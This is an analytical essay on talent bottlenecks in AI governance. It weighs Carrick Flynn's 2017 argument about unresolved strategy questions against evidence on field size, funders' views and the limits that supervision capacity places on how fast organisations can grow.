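# Talent Bottlenecks in AI Governance: Why Many Capable People Struggle to Contribute Directly

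## The field, its employers and what a bottleneck is

AI governance is research and practical work on how governments, companies and international bodies should handle advanced AI. It is part of the wider field of AI safety, which also includes technical research on AI systems. Since at least 2017, employers in AI governance have said they are short of people while turning most applicants away. Carrick Flynn described the problem that year in a post about recruiting for the field.

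The complaint has persisted although the field has grown a good deal. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Weronika Zurek (2026) gathered roughly three years of writing on hiring across AI safety. She reports, on anecdotal evidence, that generalist openings, meaning jobs in operations or in running training programmes, often attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. For governance and policy, she found 15 to 20 fellowships, which are paid, temporary placements that train people and let employers see how they work. Most had plenty of applications, but at least a few took fewer people than they had room for.

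### The kinds of work

*The longtermist AI governance landscape* (Sam Clarke, 2022) arranges the field's work on a spectrum from foundational to applied. The paper covers the part of AI governance motivated by concern for AI's very long-term effects, but the spectrum fits the rest of the field well enough.

AI strategy research, at the foundational end of the field, studies how humanity can best manage the transition to advanced AI. It looks for broad goals that would improve the odds of a good outcome. Forecasting when transformative AI will arrive is part of this research. Clarke notes that if the date is near, slowly building up a large body of experts in the field looks less promising. Tactics research, as he calls it, then looks for plans that serve a chosen goal, such as practices that would let outsiders check what a developer claims about its systems.

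Policy development turns a plan into a precise request that an official could act on, worded to suit the political setting. Advocates work out who should make the request, to whom and when, while civil servants and company staff carry out the policy. Policy implementation, taken broadly, covers both groups, though Clarke lists advocacy separately. He also warns against picturing a one-way flow from theory to practice, since researchers need to know what is politically feasible before they recommend anything.

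These jobs require different habits. Clarke describes policy work as involving less solitary thinking than research and more meetings to find out who has authority over a decision, what they care about, and how to get several parties to endorse the same text. Details matter a great deal, because a subtle loophole can make a regulation useless. Someone who excels at one of these jobs, such as researching open-ended strategy questions, may therefore be a poor hire for another, such as a post in a ministry. Job-seekers learn very little from hearing that "AI governance needs talent" unless they are also told which of these jobs is short of people.

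Every organisation also needs operations staff, who manage contracts, pay salaries and run recruitment. Zurek observes that employers can usually fill finance and legal posts from outside the AI safety community, but programme management tends to require someone who already knows the field. Field-building, which is close to operations, consists of running courses and fellowships, advising people on careers, and matching candidates with employers.

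### Who the employers are

*How to pursue a career in AI governance and coordination* (2023), by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, divides work in the field into six categories: government, research on policy and strategy, industry, advocacy and lobbying, third-party auditing and evaluation, and international coordination. Each category has its own employers, and hiring works quite differently from one category to another.

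Research institutes are the employers most visible from inside the field. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) publishes research, advises AI companies and government bodies on request, and runs fellowships whose alumni have gone on to Google DeepMind and the US Senate. Think tanks and advocacy groups overlap with such institutes. *The US AI policy landscape*, a guide to American employers, attributes their influence to research, lobbying, shaping public narratives and supplying people to government.

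Governments hold the formal powers. The same guide presents the Executive Office of the President as an especially strong place to work because its staff set the agenda, propose budgets and can move quickly in a crisis. Federal agencies, Congress and large states such as California matter because they control money and write or interpret the rules. But few of the world's applicants can take these jobs. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*, most federal roles require US citizenship and a willingness to live in Washington or travel there regularly, and many are partisan, so the openings depend on which party holds power.

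AI companies employ people to write internal safety policies, handle compliance and deal with governments. There is little public information about their staffing. In an opinion column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Parmy Olson (2026) suggested, based on a rough estimate, that the people working on safety might all fit on one transatlantic flight. Her estimate was for safety roles in general, and governance posts are only a part of those.

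### How large the field is

The best-known count is Stephen McAleese's (2025). *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in technical AI safety research and 500 in non-technical AI safety work. One FTE is one person's full-time work, or several people's part-time work that adds up to it. McAleese's estimates for 2022 were about 300 and 100, so by these estimates non-technical work grew fivefold in three years while technical research doubled.

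The label "non-technical" covers more than AI governance. McAleese names policy, governance and advocacy as examples, but his list also includes forecasters, a group that supports whistleblowers, and the grantmaking foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). His headline total is 500 FTEs at 49 organisations, but the published list has 489 FTEs at 45 organisations, broken down by category as follows.

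| Category in McAleese's list | Organisations | FTEs | Largest employers (FTEs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 16 | 223 | European AI Office (50), GovAI (40), UK AI Security Institute (25) |
| Research | 17 | 161 | Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (25), Center for Security and Emerging Technology (20) |
| Advocacy | 9 | 79 | Pause AI (20), The Future Society (18) |
| Forecasting | 1 | 20 | Epoch AI (20) |
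| Whistleblower support and watchdogs | 2 | 6 | The AI Whistleblower Initiative (5) |

In the same list, the European AI Office, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart account for 85 FTEs, and OpenAI and DeepMind for 20 between them. Nearly four-fifths of the total is elsewhere, mainly at institutes, think tanks and advocacy groups. The world's AI governance work is probably not distributed this way. The list includes no legislatures and no policy team at Anthropic.

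The omissions follow from McAleese's method. He used Google Search and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, to find organisations, then visited their websites and estimated staff numbers himself. For the non-technical organisations, he guessed what fraction of employees worked on AI safety. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI objected in the comments that this counts people at AI safety organisations rather than people who work on AI safety. Many people do such work in places that never use the label, and he thought Chinese groups in particular were missing. Another commenter asked about Good Ancestors, Pour Demain and the Centre for Future Generations, and McAleese replied that he had not come across them.

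There is also some overcounting. An employee of the Leverhulme Centre pointed out that it covers a broad range of ethics and humanities topics, and that perhaps a quarter of its 25 FTEs did work relevant to the governance of transformative AI. McAleese acknowledged that he may have overestimated in such cases.

The fivefold growth may also be overstated, though the field has certainly grown. Organisations that McAleese dates to 2023 or later make up about 195 of the 489 FTEs. The remaining 294 or so work at organisations that already existed in 2022, and they number nearly three times his estimate of 100 for all non-technical work that year. It seems likely that these older organisations grew and that the 2022 estimate left some of them out. His own fitted trend of about 30% a year would give a little more than a doubling in three years. As further evidence of growth, he notes that 45 researchers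 used the "AI governance" tag on Google Scholar in 2022 and more than 300 do now, but researchers choose their own tags and this one has become fashionable.

None of the newer figures is for governance alone. In *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, written for 80,000 Hours, Qureshi (2026) thought McAleese's combined total of 1,100 might be an undercount and estimated that "a few thousand" people, across all kinds of work, were focused on the most important risks from AI. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, wrote in an undated comment that the organisation had commissioned more recent estimates but that nobody had published them. His own guess, for work on misalignment alone (the risk that AI systems pursue aims their makers did not intend), was thousands of people rather than tens of thousands. When Zurek surveyed the literature in April 2026, she listed a reasonably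 reliable headcount among the things somebody ought to publish. McAleese's 500 therefore remains the figure to use for governance, as a rough count of people at organisations he could find.

### What a bottleneck is

A bottleneck is the input that would raise the field's output most if there were slightly more of it. One can look for it with a marginal test, which measures how much more useful work results from adding a small amount of one input while holding the others fixed. The inputs here are applicants, supervisors (experienced people who direct and train newcomers), jobs and grants. Because a supervisor costs far more than an extra application, funders should compare what equal spending on each input would achieve.

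An organisation can have many suitable applicants and still be short of staff. For example, a hypothetical institute has 200 suitable applicants and money for ten posts, but its two supervisors can each train only three newcomers a year, so it hires six people.

- One more applicant: it still hires six.
- Money for one more post: it still hires six.
- One more supervisor: it hires nine.

The number of hires is min(*a*, *p*, 3*s*), where *a* is the number of suitable applicants, *p* the number of posts and *s* the number of supervisors. The director could truthfully say that the institute needs people, that four posts are empty, and that it has just rejected 194 applicants.

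Now suppose that only four of the 200 applicants are suitable. The institute hires all four, and supervision no longer limits hiring. One more *suitable* applicant would add a hire, but each new applicant from the same pool has only a 2% chance of being suitable, so one more hire would take about fifty more applications. Training people might therefore be a good remedy, while advertising the post more widely would help little. The number of applications is the same in this case and the original one, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

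The bottleneck can also shift from one input to another. In the original example, a third supervisor allows three more hires, but a fourth allows only one because there is only money for ten posts. Real organisations are less rigid than the formula. An experienced recruit needs less supervision, and a good supervisor can take on a fourth trainee, though the other three will be somewhat worse off. Adding more of any of several inputs can therefore help, and the dispute is about which would help most.

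The marginal test concerns the field's total output, and two kinds of evidence are easy to mistake for it. Employers often report which posts are hardest to fill, but these aren't necessarily the posts that would add most to the field's output. Employers also fill vacancies by hiring from each other. An institute that hires a researcher away from a think tank ends its own shortage but creates one at the think tank, so the move counts only if the researcher does more good at the institute.

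Institutional capacity is the posts, managers, administration and money that let organisations employ people usefully. For example, Zurek argues that one good head of operations might allow an organisation to hire several more researchers. Absorptive capacity is the number of newcomers an organisation can take in and make productive in a given time. An organisation may have the money for thirty more staff but be able to train only ten of them in a year. Longview Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, went from four grantmakers to ten in a year. Zurek suspects that much faster growth would have lowered quality, but stresses that this is a guess.

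Fellowships show the difference between training people and employing them. GovAI hosted a record 74 people on its three-month fellowship in 2025, while McAleese puts its staff at about 40. An institute of that size could hardly keep more than a few of its fellows, so the rest depend on openings at other employers.

There are four main explanations for why capable people do not get jobs in the field. Existing organisations may be unable to absorb more newcomers, mainly because they lack supervisors. People with the right skills may be scarce, even if many others apply. Suitable people may already be applying, but employers cannot identify them. Or founders and funders may have created too few organisations, and therefore too few jobs, for the people who could fill them.

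## The 2017 argument: open questions and too few institutions

In *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (2017), Carrick Flynn tried to explain why a field so short of people could use so few of those who offered to help. For more than a year he had been the main recruiter at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which studied big-picture questions about humanity's future, and he also managed its AI strategy programme. The post gave his own views, not the institute's. He wrote it for effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and especially for those who already wanted to work on AI because of its possible effect on the long-term future. His evidence is what he had seen while recruiting. He gives no count of applicants or rejections, and his only figure for vacancies is the four operations posts FHI would soon need to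 fill.

The post is now labeled "No longer endorsed". Flynn gives no reason in the post or in *All of carrickflynn's Comments + Replies*, the forum's list of his comments. About three years after the post was published, a reader asked him for an updated assessment, but the thread contains no answer. Readers therefore can't tell which of his claims he has given up, and have to judge them on their merits.

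### The premises and the conclusion

Flynn makes his case under several headings, but it comes down to four premises and a conclusion.

1. A good strategy for advanced AI depends on large questions that nobody has yet defined well enough to study.
2. Few people can turn such questions into ones that others can work on, and recruiters can rarely spot those people in advance.
3. Until strategy research produces clearer answers, most concrete policy work has to wait.
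4. Organisations in the field lack the managers and administrators they would need to take in many new researchers.

**Conclusion:** a large majority of the people who want to work in the field, including extremely talented ones, cannot contribute directly yet.

The premises concern different kinds of work. An economist who wants to do research cannot yet work on the most important questions, because they are not in a form economics can address. Someone who would rather lobby or work in a ministry has no settled policy to promote. Even a person who could do the early research may find nobody at an institute to organise the work around them.

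Flynn did name exceptions. He wanted experts on Chinese politics, international relations, forecasting, quantitative social science and law, people with senior experience in policy or defence, and operations staff ranging from experienced managers to recent graduates. The conclusion therefore depends on the unstated assumption that people with these skills were a small share of those who wanted to help. Flynn had seen the applicants and was in a good position to know, but he doesn't defend it.

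The claim that policy had to wait also has exceptions. Flynn thought it was safe to advise governments to fund safety research, commit to developing AI for the common good, and avoid arms races. Beyond that, he saw too much uncertainty to advise on questions such as whether a country should have a national AI laboratory or whether developers should be strictly liable for accidents, meaning liable even if they had taken care. He also thought mistakes would be hard to undo, because an arms race is much easier to start than to stop, and a legislature is unlikely to pass the opposite of a law it was recently lobbied to pass.

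### Which limit Flynn put first

Flynn ranks unresolved research as the main limit. He says twice in the body of the post that the shortage of institutional capacity is a lesser problem, although his opening summary mentions both in the same sentence and could make them seem equal. The shortage still makes the research problem worse, because it is hard to build an effective research group without managers and administrators.

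Flynn ranks them this way because he thinks research creates jobs. Hiring at the hypothetical institute described earlier depended on fixed numbers of suitable applicants, posts and supervisors, but in Flynn's account the number of worthwhile posts grows as researchers clear up questions. Someone who turns one vague question into ten definite ones might create work for ten researchers, and later for the officials and advocates who use their results. Flynn speaks of dozens or hundreds of such jobs but offers no evidence for numbers that large, and his ranking depends on them. If the early research created only two or three jobs, an extra administrator might well be worth more.

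A reviewer of his draft pointed out that the two shortages were circular. The field needed new institutions to house strategy research, but nobody could know which ones to build until researchers had answered more of the foundational questions, and those answers would have to come largely from the new institutions.

Flynn tentatively proposed, for example, that governments should jointly fund AI research projects in neutral countries, with membership open to all. Miles Brundage, who commented on the draft, warned that big new projects might leak information and make the issue more political. Governments could instead subsidise existing developers that agreed to inspections. A joint laboratory would need scientists and a founding agreement between states, while an inspection scheme would need auditors and rules about what they may see. Until someone has worked out which would do more to prevent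 an arms race, it makes little sense to recruit for either.

The circularity is much less of a problem for research institutes, because they can change their questions as they learn. When Flynn wrote, FHI was already trying to turn its strategy programme into a larger research group. He became founding assistant director of the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, according to *Carrick Flynn*, a staff profile from CSET, the Washington centre where he later worked. He and his colleagues were able to set up an institute that could study both inspections and a joint laboratory without first knowing which was better.

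### What disentanglement research involves

Flynn coined the term disentanglement research for work in areas where the concepts, questions and methods are still unclear. It is a type of research rather than a field, so an economist or a physicist could also do it. His model for this work was Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who led FHI. When a reader asked which existing discipline came closest, Flynn named very good analytic philosophy, and also gave Thomas Schelling's work on nuclear security and Ronald Coase's in economics as examples.

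Ben Garfinkel, another of the draft's reviewers, gave the clearest example of a question that needs such work. He asked which scenarios for AI development are plausible and how their policy implications differ. AI might improve steadily and piecemeal, as technology did during the industrial revolution, or sudden breakthroughs might take it in one jump from the systems of 2017 to systems more capable than people at nearly everything. Garfinkel thought something unlike either extreme was more likely. Robin Hanson, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Eric Drexler had all written about the future of AI and each emphasised a different picture, but they had found it difficult to explain to one another exactly what they meant. Terms such as "recursive self-improvement", the idea that AI systems might build better AI systems, were too vague to make their differences clear.

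To disentangle the question, a researcher would have to work out what these writers disagree about. They may disagree about the speed of progress, or about whether a single project pulls far ahead of the rest. The researcher could then define a few scenarios precisely and ask how a given policy would fare in each. Garfinkel wanted to be able to say that a policy would help in scenarios A and B but not in C. The table below tries this with his two extremes and two policies discussed above. The entries are illustrative guesses, not his findings.

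| Policy | Steady, piecemeal improvement | Sudden jump |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for AI accidents | Probably helps: small accidents come first, and courts and insurers learn from them | Probably helps little: the first serious accident may cost more than any developer could pay |
| Inspections of leading developers | Helps, though inspectors may have many developers to cover | Helps only if inspectors are in place before the jump |

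The comparison produces narrower questions. A lawyer and an economist need no view on superintelligence to estimate how large a claim a leading developer could pay. Someone who has worked in nuclear inspections might know how long it takes to train an inspector. On Flynn's account, this is how one person's disentanglement creates work for others. But if the researcher leaves out the scenario that occurs, much of the later work will address the wrong question.

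Jade Leung, who also reviewed the draft, described other forms the work could take. A researcher might produce a conceptual model of one part of the field, showing its components and how they affect each other, or break a future scenario down into hypotheses that do not overlap and together cover every possibility.

### Objections from reviewers and readers

Not all of Flynn's reviewers accepted that disentanglement was central. By his account, they disagreed about how many well-defined questions remained in 2017 and how much the answers would help. If there were plenty of such questions, institutes could have put ordinary economists and lawyers to work on them immediately, and the main reason for turning away such applicants would have been a lack of posts or managers.

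Leung raised a related problem with Flynn's definitions, which divide the work into strategy research and policy implementation and leave out research on the mechanisms that could put a strategy into effect. People with conventional training in law or public policy might do this research well, and by 2023 employers were asking for policy developers. Flynn published her comment and agreed that it revealed an important gap, but he did not change his conclusion to account for it.

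One reader disputed the idea that theorists should go first. AI strategy depends on governments, companies and academic communities, and people may learn how such complex organisations work by dealing with them rather than by theorising. The reader, who had experience of the medical establishment, expected that if ten clever effective altruists drew up neat hypotheses about it, someone with years in medicine could refute them in minutes. Strategy research would then need people with senior experience in the relevant organisations. Such people are hard to find, so the reader argued that others should go and work in these organisations, on less important issues if necessary.

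Flynn had partly allowed for this by asking for people with high-level experience in government and defence. But he presented government jobs mainly as positions from which to act later, while the reader thought junior officials were already learning things that strategy researchers need to know. The objection seems right about questions such as whether a ministry could enforce a licensing rule. It applies less to Garfinkel's question, because people can't learn from working in a ministry whether AI will advance gradually or in a jump.

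Another reader doubted that the questions would ever be resolved. The reader argued that trying to foresee every pitfall of a policy may be as hopeless as trying to foresee every flaw in an AI system's design, and that some policies might have to take effect within one to five years. It could be better to act, watch the results and correct the mistakes. The commenter klevanoff agreed that waiting for certainty was impractical and argued that delay would also cede influence to less careful people. Klevanoff added that early mistakes can be useful lessons if they are reversible, though it may not be clear in advance which ones are.

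Flynn's worry about lasting mistakes is a good reason to delay policies that are hard to undo, but a poor reason to delay those a government can easily reverse. A government can amend a reporting rule after a year, but closing a national AI laboratory will do little good if rival states have already built their own in response. To support his claim that *most* policy work had to wait, Flynn would need to estimate how many policies are hard to undo, and he doesn't. Klevanoff suggested research on this point.

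Readers complained most about the skill of disentanglement research. Several could not tell what it was, and one searched the websites of FHI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for the word and found nothing. Flynn admitted that he had tried the work and failed, and that he had no idea what made people good at it. The only reliable sign of ability he knew of was a record of having done it. His advice to people who were unsure of their ability was to find a suitably messy question and try to make progress on it.

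This is a weak basis for career advice. Someone who tries and fails cannot tell whether they lack the aptitude or just the practice. Someone else may read that much cleverer people have struggled, decide not to try, and never build the record that recruiters look for. One reader said, in effect, that Flynn had announced a problem and immediately discouraged everyone from helping to solve it. The same reader proposed that Bostrom design a test in which candidates would spend an afternoon writing a page or two on an under-defined question. If good disentanglement is as easy to recognise as Flynn claimed, markers could dismiss most entries within a paragraph. The test might still fail, because an afternoon's essay may be a poor guide to work that takes months, but trying it would have taken little effort.

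A little evidence suggests that FHI did find it hard to pick people in advance. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, the institute's final report, estimates that "maybe about 30%" of recruits were offered an extension to their initial contract. It presents this as a deliberate policy of taking chances on people who might not work out. However, the figure is a recollection and covers the whole institute, not just AI strategy. Some of the recruits who were not offered an extension may also have done good work and missed out for other reasons.

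### The strategy premise from 2019 to 2021

Two years after Flynn's post, Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson developed the claim about unresolved questions into a general model. *A case for strategy research* (2019) concerns existential risks, threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential, including AI. It cites Flynn as evidence that others saw similar uncertainty in the field. It also served as a justification for founding Convergence, the strategy research organisation where all three worked, so they had an interest in the conclusion.

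They arrange research in levels, starting with values research, which asks what to aim for, followed by strategy research, tactics research and implementation. They suggest that the total value of research at each level follows an S-curve as the field matures. Progress is slow at first because the level above is unclear and the questions need disentangling. It speeds up once each successful project gives researchers ideas for several more. It slows again when researchers have answered the big questions or found them intractable, and further effort does more good at the level below.

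They describe the curve in words, but it can be expressed mathematically with the logistic function, a standard S-curve. If *V* is the share of the total attainable value that researchers have already achieved, the value added by a little more research is proportional to *V*(1 − *V*). This is 0.0475 when *V* is 5% or 95%, and 0.25 when *V* is 50%, so an extra researcher achieves about a fifth as much near the beginning or end as in the middle. Slow progress is therefore equally consistent with a young field that will soon speed up and an exhausted one.

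On this model, implementation can continue while strategy is unfinished. Rozendal and colleagues recommend putting *marginal* effort into strategy while keeping some people on tactics and even on implementation. They also list conditions under which acting on a best guess would be better: little time is left, existing knowledge is sufficient but few people are willing to use it, or others are about to do something hard to reverse. In the discussion below the article, Rozendal narrowed their warning about premature action further, writing that observing an institution from inside could be very valuable and did not seem very risky, as long as one did not try to make big changes. He thereby conceded much of what Flynn's reader with the medical background had argued.

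A commenter named Max thought many considerations that could overturn the field's priorities remained undiscovered, but that this kind of research had already found nearly all those it reliably could. He added that Convergence could prove him wrong by producing valuable strategy research within the next few years.

By 2021 the funder's view was closer to Max's. Luke Muehlhauser (2021), in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, described what was holding back grants for AI governance at Open Philanthropy, where he led them. He had commented on Flynn's draft in 2017, so the two accounts are not fully independent. He was also writing about obstacles to *grantmaking*, within the part of the field motivated by longtermism, which gives great weight to humanity's long-term future. He listed three:

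- Very few people were sympathetic to longtermism, and even fewer had the skills and interests for AI governance. He guessed that there were a few thousand primarily longtermist people in the world.
- Nobody knew which intermediate goals would do much good, or even which would do more good than harm. An intermediate goal is a change that people could work towards now in the hope of a better eventual outcome.
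- It was difficult to design research projects that could clarify these goals if the researchers did not themselves approach the issues as longtermists.

Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with experienced people in the field. They agreed on very little, perhaps less than they had a few years earlier, and they disagreed about whether faster or slower AI progress would be safer. He suggested that any decline in agreement might be partly because more people had gained experience and brought their own views. He did not think a funder needed consensus before spending large sums, but he took the disagreement as a sign that the questions were hard.

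His account explains more exactly than Flynn's how strategic uncertainty can limit hiring. A funder that knows which goals are worth pursuing can pay anyone who pursues them well, whatever that person believes about the far future. A funder that does not know has to rely more on the judgement of the people it pays, and it will tend to look for those who share its values. The same number of capable applicants then contains fewer whom it is willing to fund. (Most of Muehlhauser's grants did in fact support people who were not longtermists, as far as he knew, but he found good opportunities of this kind scarce as well.)

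The 2021 post gives less support to Flynn's ranking. Muehlhauser reported that several people, himself included, had worked on strategic questions for years without clearly improving the situation. That supports Flynn's claim that the questions are hard, but it doesn't show that they were the bottleneck. If more strategy researchers had produced little clarity, funding another might have been a poor use of money even though the lack of clarity was holding up everything else.

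Muehlhauser did credit some research with small gains. The work he found especially informative included forecasts of when advanced AI might arrive, studies of the semiconductor supply chain and Hanson's book *The Age of Em*. This is one funder's list, and part of the forecasting came from his own employer. Still, much of it is the kind of empirical or quantitative work that Flynn had wanted from domain experts, and less of it is the conceptual untangling that Flynn had put first.

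One reader, weeatquince, disputed that people had seriously tried to identify intermediate goals, saying that published research contained few lists of possible goals and very little scenario planning. Staff at several institutes had told weeatquince that such work was not happening, or that it was another organisation's job. Weeatquince also did not think the task was especially hard, and suggested that one sensible goal was for key decision-makers to be well equipped to make good choices. This goal already implied policies such as clear lines of responsibility when armed forces buy software.

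Muehlhauser replied that little of this work was going on at any one time, but people had done a fair amount of it privately over the years. It had usually failed to convince anyone not already sympathetic to its conclusions. Even the goal of making governments better informed about AI lacked general support, often because people doubted it would matter much rather than because they thought it harmful. Weeatquince still has a good point, because outsiders could not check or build on private work, so its failure to persuade a small circle is limited evidence that the questions were intractable. Better publication might have achieved more than additional researchers.

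### How far it holds in 2025 and 2026

The questions remain open. *Strategic Perspectives on Long-term AI Governance* starts from the claim that the community lacks strategic clarity, and sets out fifteen rival views of the field's task, with the assumptions and recommendations of each. This is in a sense the taxonomy Garfinkel asked for, though it classifies people's views rather than scenarios, and it did not reduce them to one. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, Brundage still listed "AI grand strategy" among the subjects he wanted to study.

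Policy work, however, went ahead before these questions were answered. The European AI Office, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart all employ people in the field, and none of them existed when Flynn wrote. *Reflections on AISI*, written by someone who worked at the British institute, reports many cases in which technical research and reasoning informed key policy choices. The author believes strongly in the institute's work, and the examples do not prove that the policies were wise. But they are hard to reconcile with the idea that policy staff have nothing useful to do until strategists agree.

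Employers have also begun to combine the two kinds of work that Flynn placed in sequence. In June 2026 a fellow of the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, announced in *That Untravell'd World* (2026) that he would lead a new Strategic Futures team at OpenAI. The team is meant to shape the company's policy on matters such as catastrophic risk, recursive self-improvement and effects on the labour market. Its staff will have to work out what the company should think about recursive self-improvement, a term Garfinkel found hopelessly vague in 2017, and also help decide what the company does. He describes the team as small, so it adds few jobs.

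Weak evidence suggests movement in the other direction. Gooen wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that he had heard that, in mid-2025, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) removed or restructured its team for setting priorities among global catastrophic risks. Most of the team apparently moved to other parts of the organisation. He knew of no public announcement, and the change may not reflect how much the funder values such research. If strategists now work within grantmaking teams, the change would even resemble the arrangement at OpenAI.

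Strategic uncertainty probably still limits hiring for some jobs. A funder that cannot tell whether a proposed international institution would help or harm has good reason not to pay for its staff. But the claim that most policy work must wait is no longer credible. Without that claim, Flynn's conclusion depends much more on institutional capacity, which he ranked as the lesser limit.

The history of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) shows how severe that limit can become. FHI says on its website that Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it, froze its hiring and fundraising from 2020. The institute closed on 16 April 2024. It still had open questions to study, and Flynn had found plenty of talented people who wanted to work on them. After the closure, Flynn wrote that dozens of organisations and thousands of people were continuing its work.

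## The case that supervision is the limit

Flynn ranked the shortage of managers below the shortage of answers, but it could explain on its own why a field rejects people it would like to have. Newcomers learn the work from experienced people, who have limited time and take years to train. If an organisation hires faster than its experienced staff can teach, the newcomers do worse work and the experienced staff get less of their own done. The hypothetical institute that hired six of its 200 suitable applicants faced this limit.

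### Penrose on the growth of firms

The economist Edith Penrose made the general argument in *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959). She wanted to know whether something in the nature of any firm limits how fast it can grow (Michie and Oughton 2024, *Edith Penrose's influence on economic analysis, strategic management and political economy*), and she concluded that the main limit is management. She developed her theory partly from a case study of the Hercules Powder Company, where she had been attached as a fellow.

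Mahoney (2009), in *50th Anniversary of Penrose (1959) Dynamic Resource-Based Approach*, summarises her reasoning, which runs roughly as follows.

1. To expand, a firm needs managers who know it and have worked together. It can't hire such people from outside, because they get this experience only by working there.
2. When the firm recruits, its existing managers have to receive the newcomers, settle them in and teach them. The time they can spare limits how many people the firm can take in.
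3. If the firm exceeds that number, people have to work together before they have learned how, and efficiency falls.
4. As the newcomers gain experience, they need less attention. The older managers get their time back, and the firm can expand again.

The limit is on the speed of growth, so a small institute can become a large one, but probably not within a year. Nair, Trendowski and Judge (2008), in a review of Penrose's *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm*, also quote her point that the plans past managers put into effect limit how quickly new staff gain experience. For example, a policy researcher can only learn to brief officials if the institute already has briefings to give.

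Penrose admitted that her theory was hard to test. Nair and colleagues quote her as saying that nobody can ever know what a given firm's maximum rate of growth would have been. Later researchers looked for consequences they could test. *Examining the Penrose effect in an international business context*, a study of Japanese firms in American industries, derives the prediction that a firm that grows fast in one period should slow down in the next, because its experienced managers are overloaded. Gander (2010), in *The managerial limit to the growth of Firms revisited*, used American data for 2003 to 2006 to test another prediction, that managerial resources grow somewhat faster than the firm rather than at the same rate. These tests concern ordinary companies, so whatever their results, they are an uncertain guide to AI governance, where an institute might slow down after a good year simply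 because a grant had ended.

Applying the argument to AI governance requires two further steps. The first is to extend it from managers to senior researchers, who often train the newcomers in a research institute. This is easy because Kor and Mahoney (2004) take Penrose's bottleneck to include top technical talent as well as managers.

The other step is harder, because Penrose was writing about a single firm, and a field can also grow when people found new organisations. Her limit applies to the whole field only if the new organisations depend on the same few experienced people as the old ones. This is probably true of institutes that do AI strategy research. It is less true of a ministry, where someone with twenty years in telecoms regulation can teach a newcomer much of the job without any background in AI governance.

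Absorptive capacity here means an organisation's ability to take in newcomers, but the term has a different, older meaning in management research. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) used it for a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it commercially. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows. An institute that employs a semiconductor engineer might quickly understand a new paper on tracking AI chips, and so have high absorptive capacity in their sense, even if the engineer has no time to train newcomers.

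The two meanings are connected, because prior knowledge also makes people easier to teach. Cohen and Levinthal cite an experiment in which students who already knew Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students learning LISP as their first programming language. A well-prepared recruit should take up less of a supervisor's time.

### What employers told MATS

The most direct recent evidence is a set of 23 interviews that John Teichman conducted in the last quarter of 2025 for MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. He interviewed hiring managers, research leads and funders from AI companies, think tanks, nonprofits, for-profit safety organisations, government bodies and grantmakers. MATS selected these organisations using its own knowledge of the field. Teichman wrote up his impressions and did not count answers, so readers can't tell how many interviewees made any particular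 point.

He found that a shortage of senior people who could supervise others was a major bottleneck for technical organisations. Even when there was money to hire, each senior researcher could take on only a limited number of juniors before quality suffered. Growing too quickly risked overwhelming existing staff.

According to MATS, this makes employers extremely selective. They look for people who need very little supervision, usually experienced researchers who can set their own agenda and contribute immediately. Because a bad hire would waste supervision they can't spare, they also give a lot of weight to references from colleagues they trust. An employer may therefore reject a capable graduate it would have hired if someone had been free to train her.

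BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* describes a similar preference. The hiring managers, some in policy work, had the most trouble finding people who cared deeply about AI risk and could lead work independently. But this is only weak evidence that supervisors are scarce, because almost any employer would prefer someone who needs little help. The MATS interviewees' comments about money are more informative, since they suggest that funding was not the only thing holding them back. A count of funded posts left empty for lack of a supervisor would be better still, but MATS doesn't give one.

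According to the interviews, some larger, well-established organisations were an exception. They clearly had the capacity to grow, but internal rules on headcount prevented them from hiring, so another supervisor would not have created a job.

It is less clear how far the finding applies to AI governance. MATS warns that it conducted fewer interviews on governance, and the main gap they revealed was in policy knowledge and government experience, not supervision. However, MATS adds that much of this cannot be learned from reading and that people need mentorships and internships in government. These require supervisors, so the shortage of experienced applicants that think tanks see may be partly the result of an earlier shortage of people to train them.

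There is also less independent evidence than the number of publications suggests. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek warns that outside the section on grantmaking, her review relies heavily on MATS and its co-executive director, Ryan Kidd. Kidd also helped edit the interview report. MATS has a stake in the findings because it trains researchers for these employers and was asking for donations when it published them. Zurek found almost no public information on what governance organisations need when they hire, so the case that supervision limits AI governance depends mostly on extrapolating from evidence about technical research. That seems reasonable for research institutes, which train people in much the same way, but riskier for lobbying groups and government departments.

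### Research managers and senior operations staff

Some supervisory work can be separated from judging research. A research manager helps researchers plan, keeps projects moving and deals with problems between newcomers and their mentors. *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026), an 80,000 Hours newsletter post based on a conversation with Kidd, calls research management a "substantial bottleneck" in technical AI safety. The job requires some familiarity with the research, good interpersonal skills and management experience, but the people drawn to the field generally want to do research. The post adds that other leaders had told 80,000 Hours similar things.

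Zurek thinks the field's rewards are partly to blame. People in companies and political parties compete to become leaders because leadership brings status and money. In AI safety, a leader takes on more risk and responsibility than a researcher but often gets little extra in return. When an organisation can't find a leader, a researcher may step in out of duty. Outsiders then see no vacancy, even if the researcher is poorly suited to the job.

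80,000 Hours also reports a lack of executives. It suggests that someone who has managed and grown a team of more than 30 people could make a big difference at a leading organisation without much direct experience of AI. Penrose's argument gives some reason for caution, since a new executive still has to learn how the organisation works and get to know its staff. But she already has management skills that would take a junior employee years to acquire, so recruiting from outside may be by far the quickest way to relieve the shortage.

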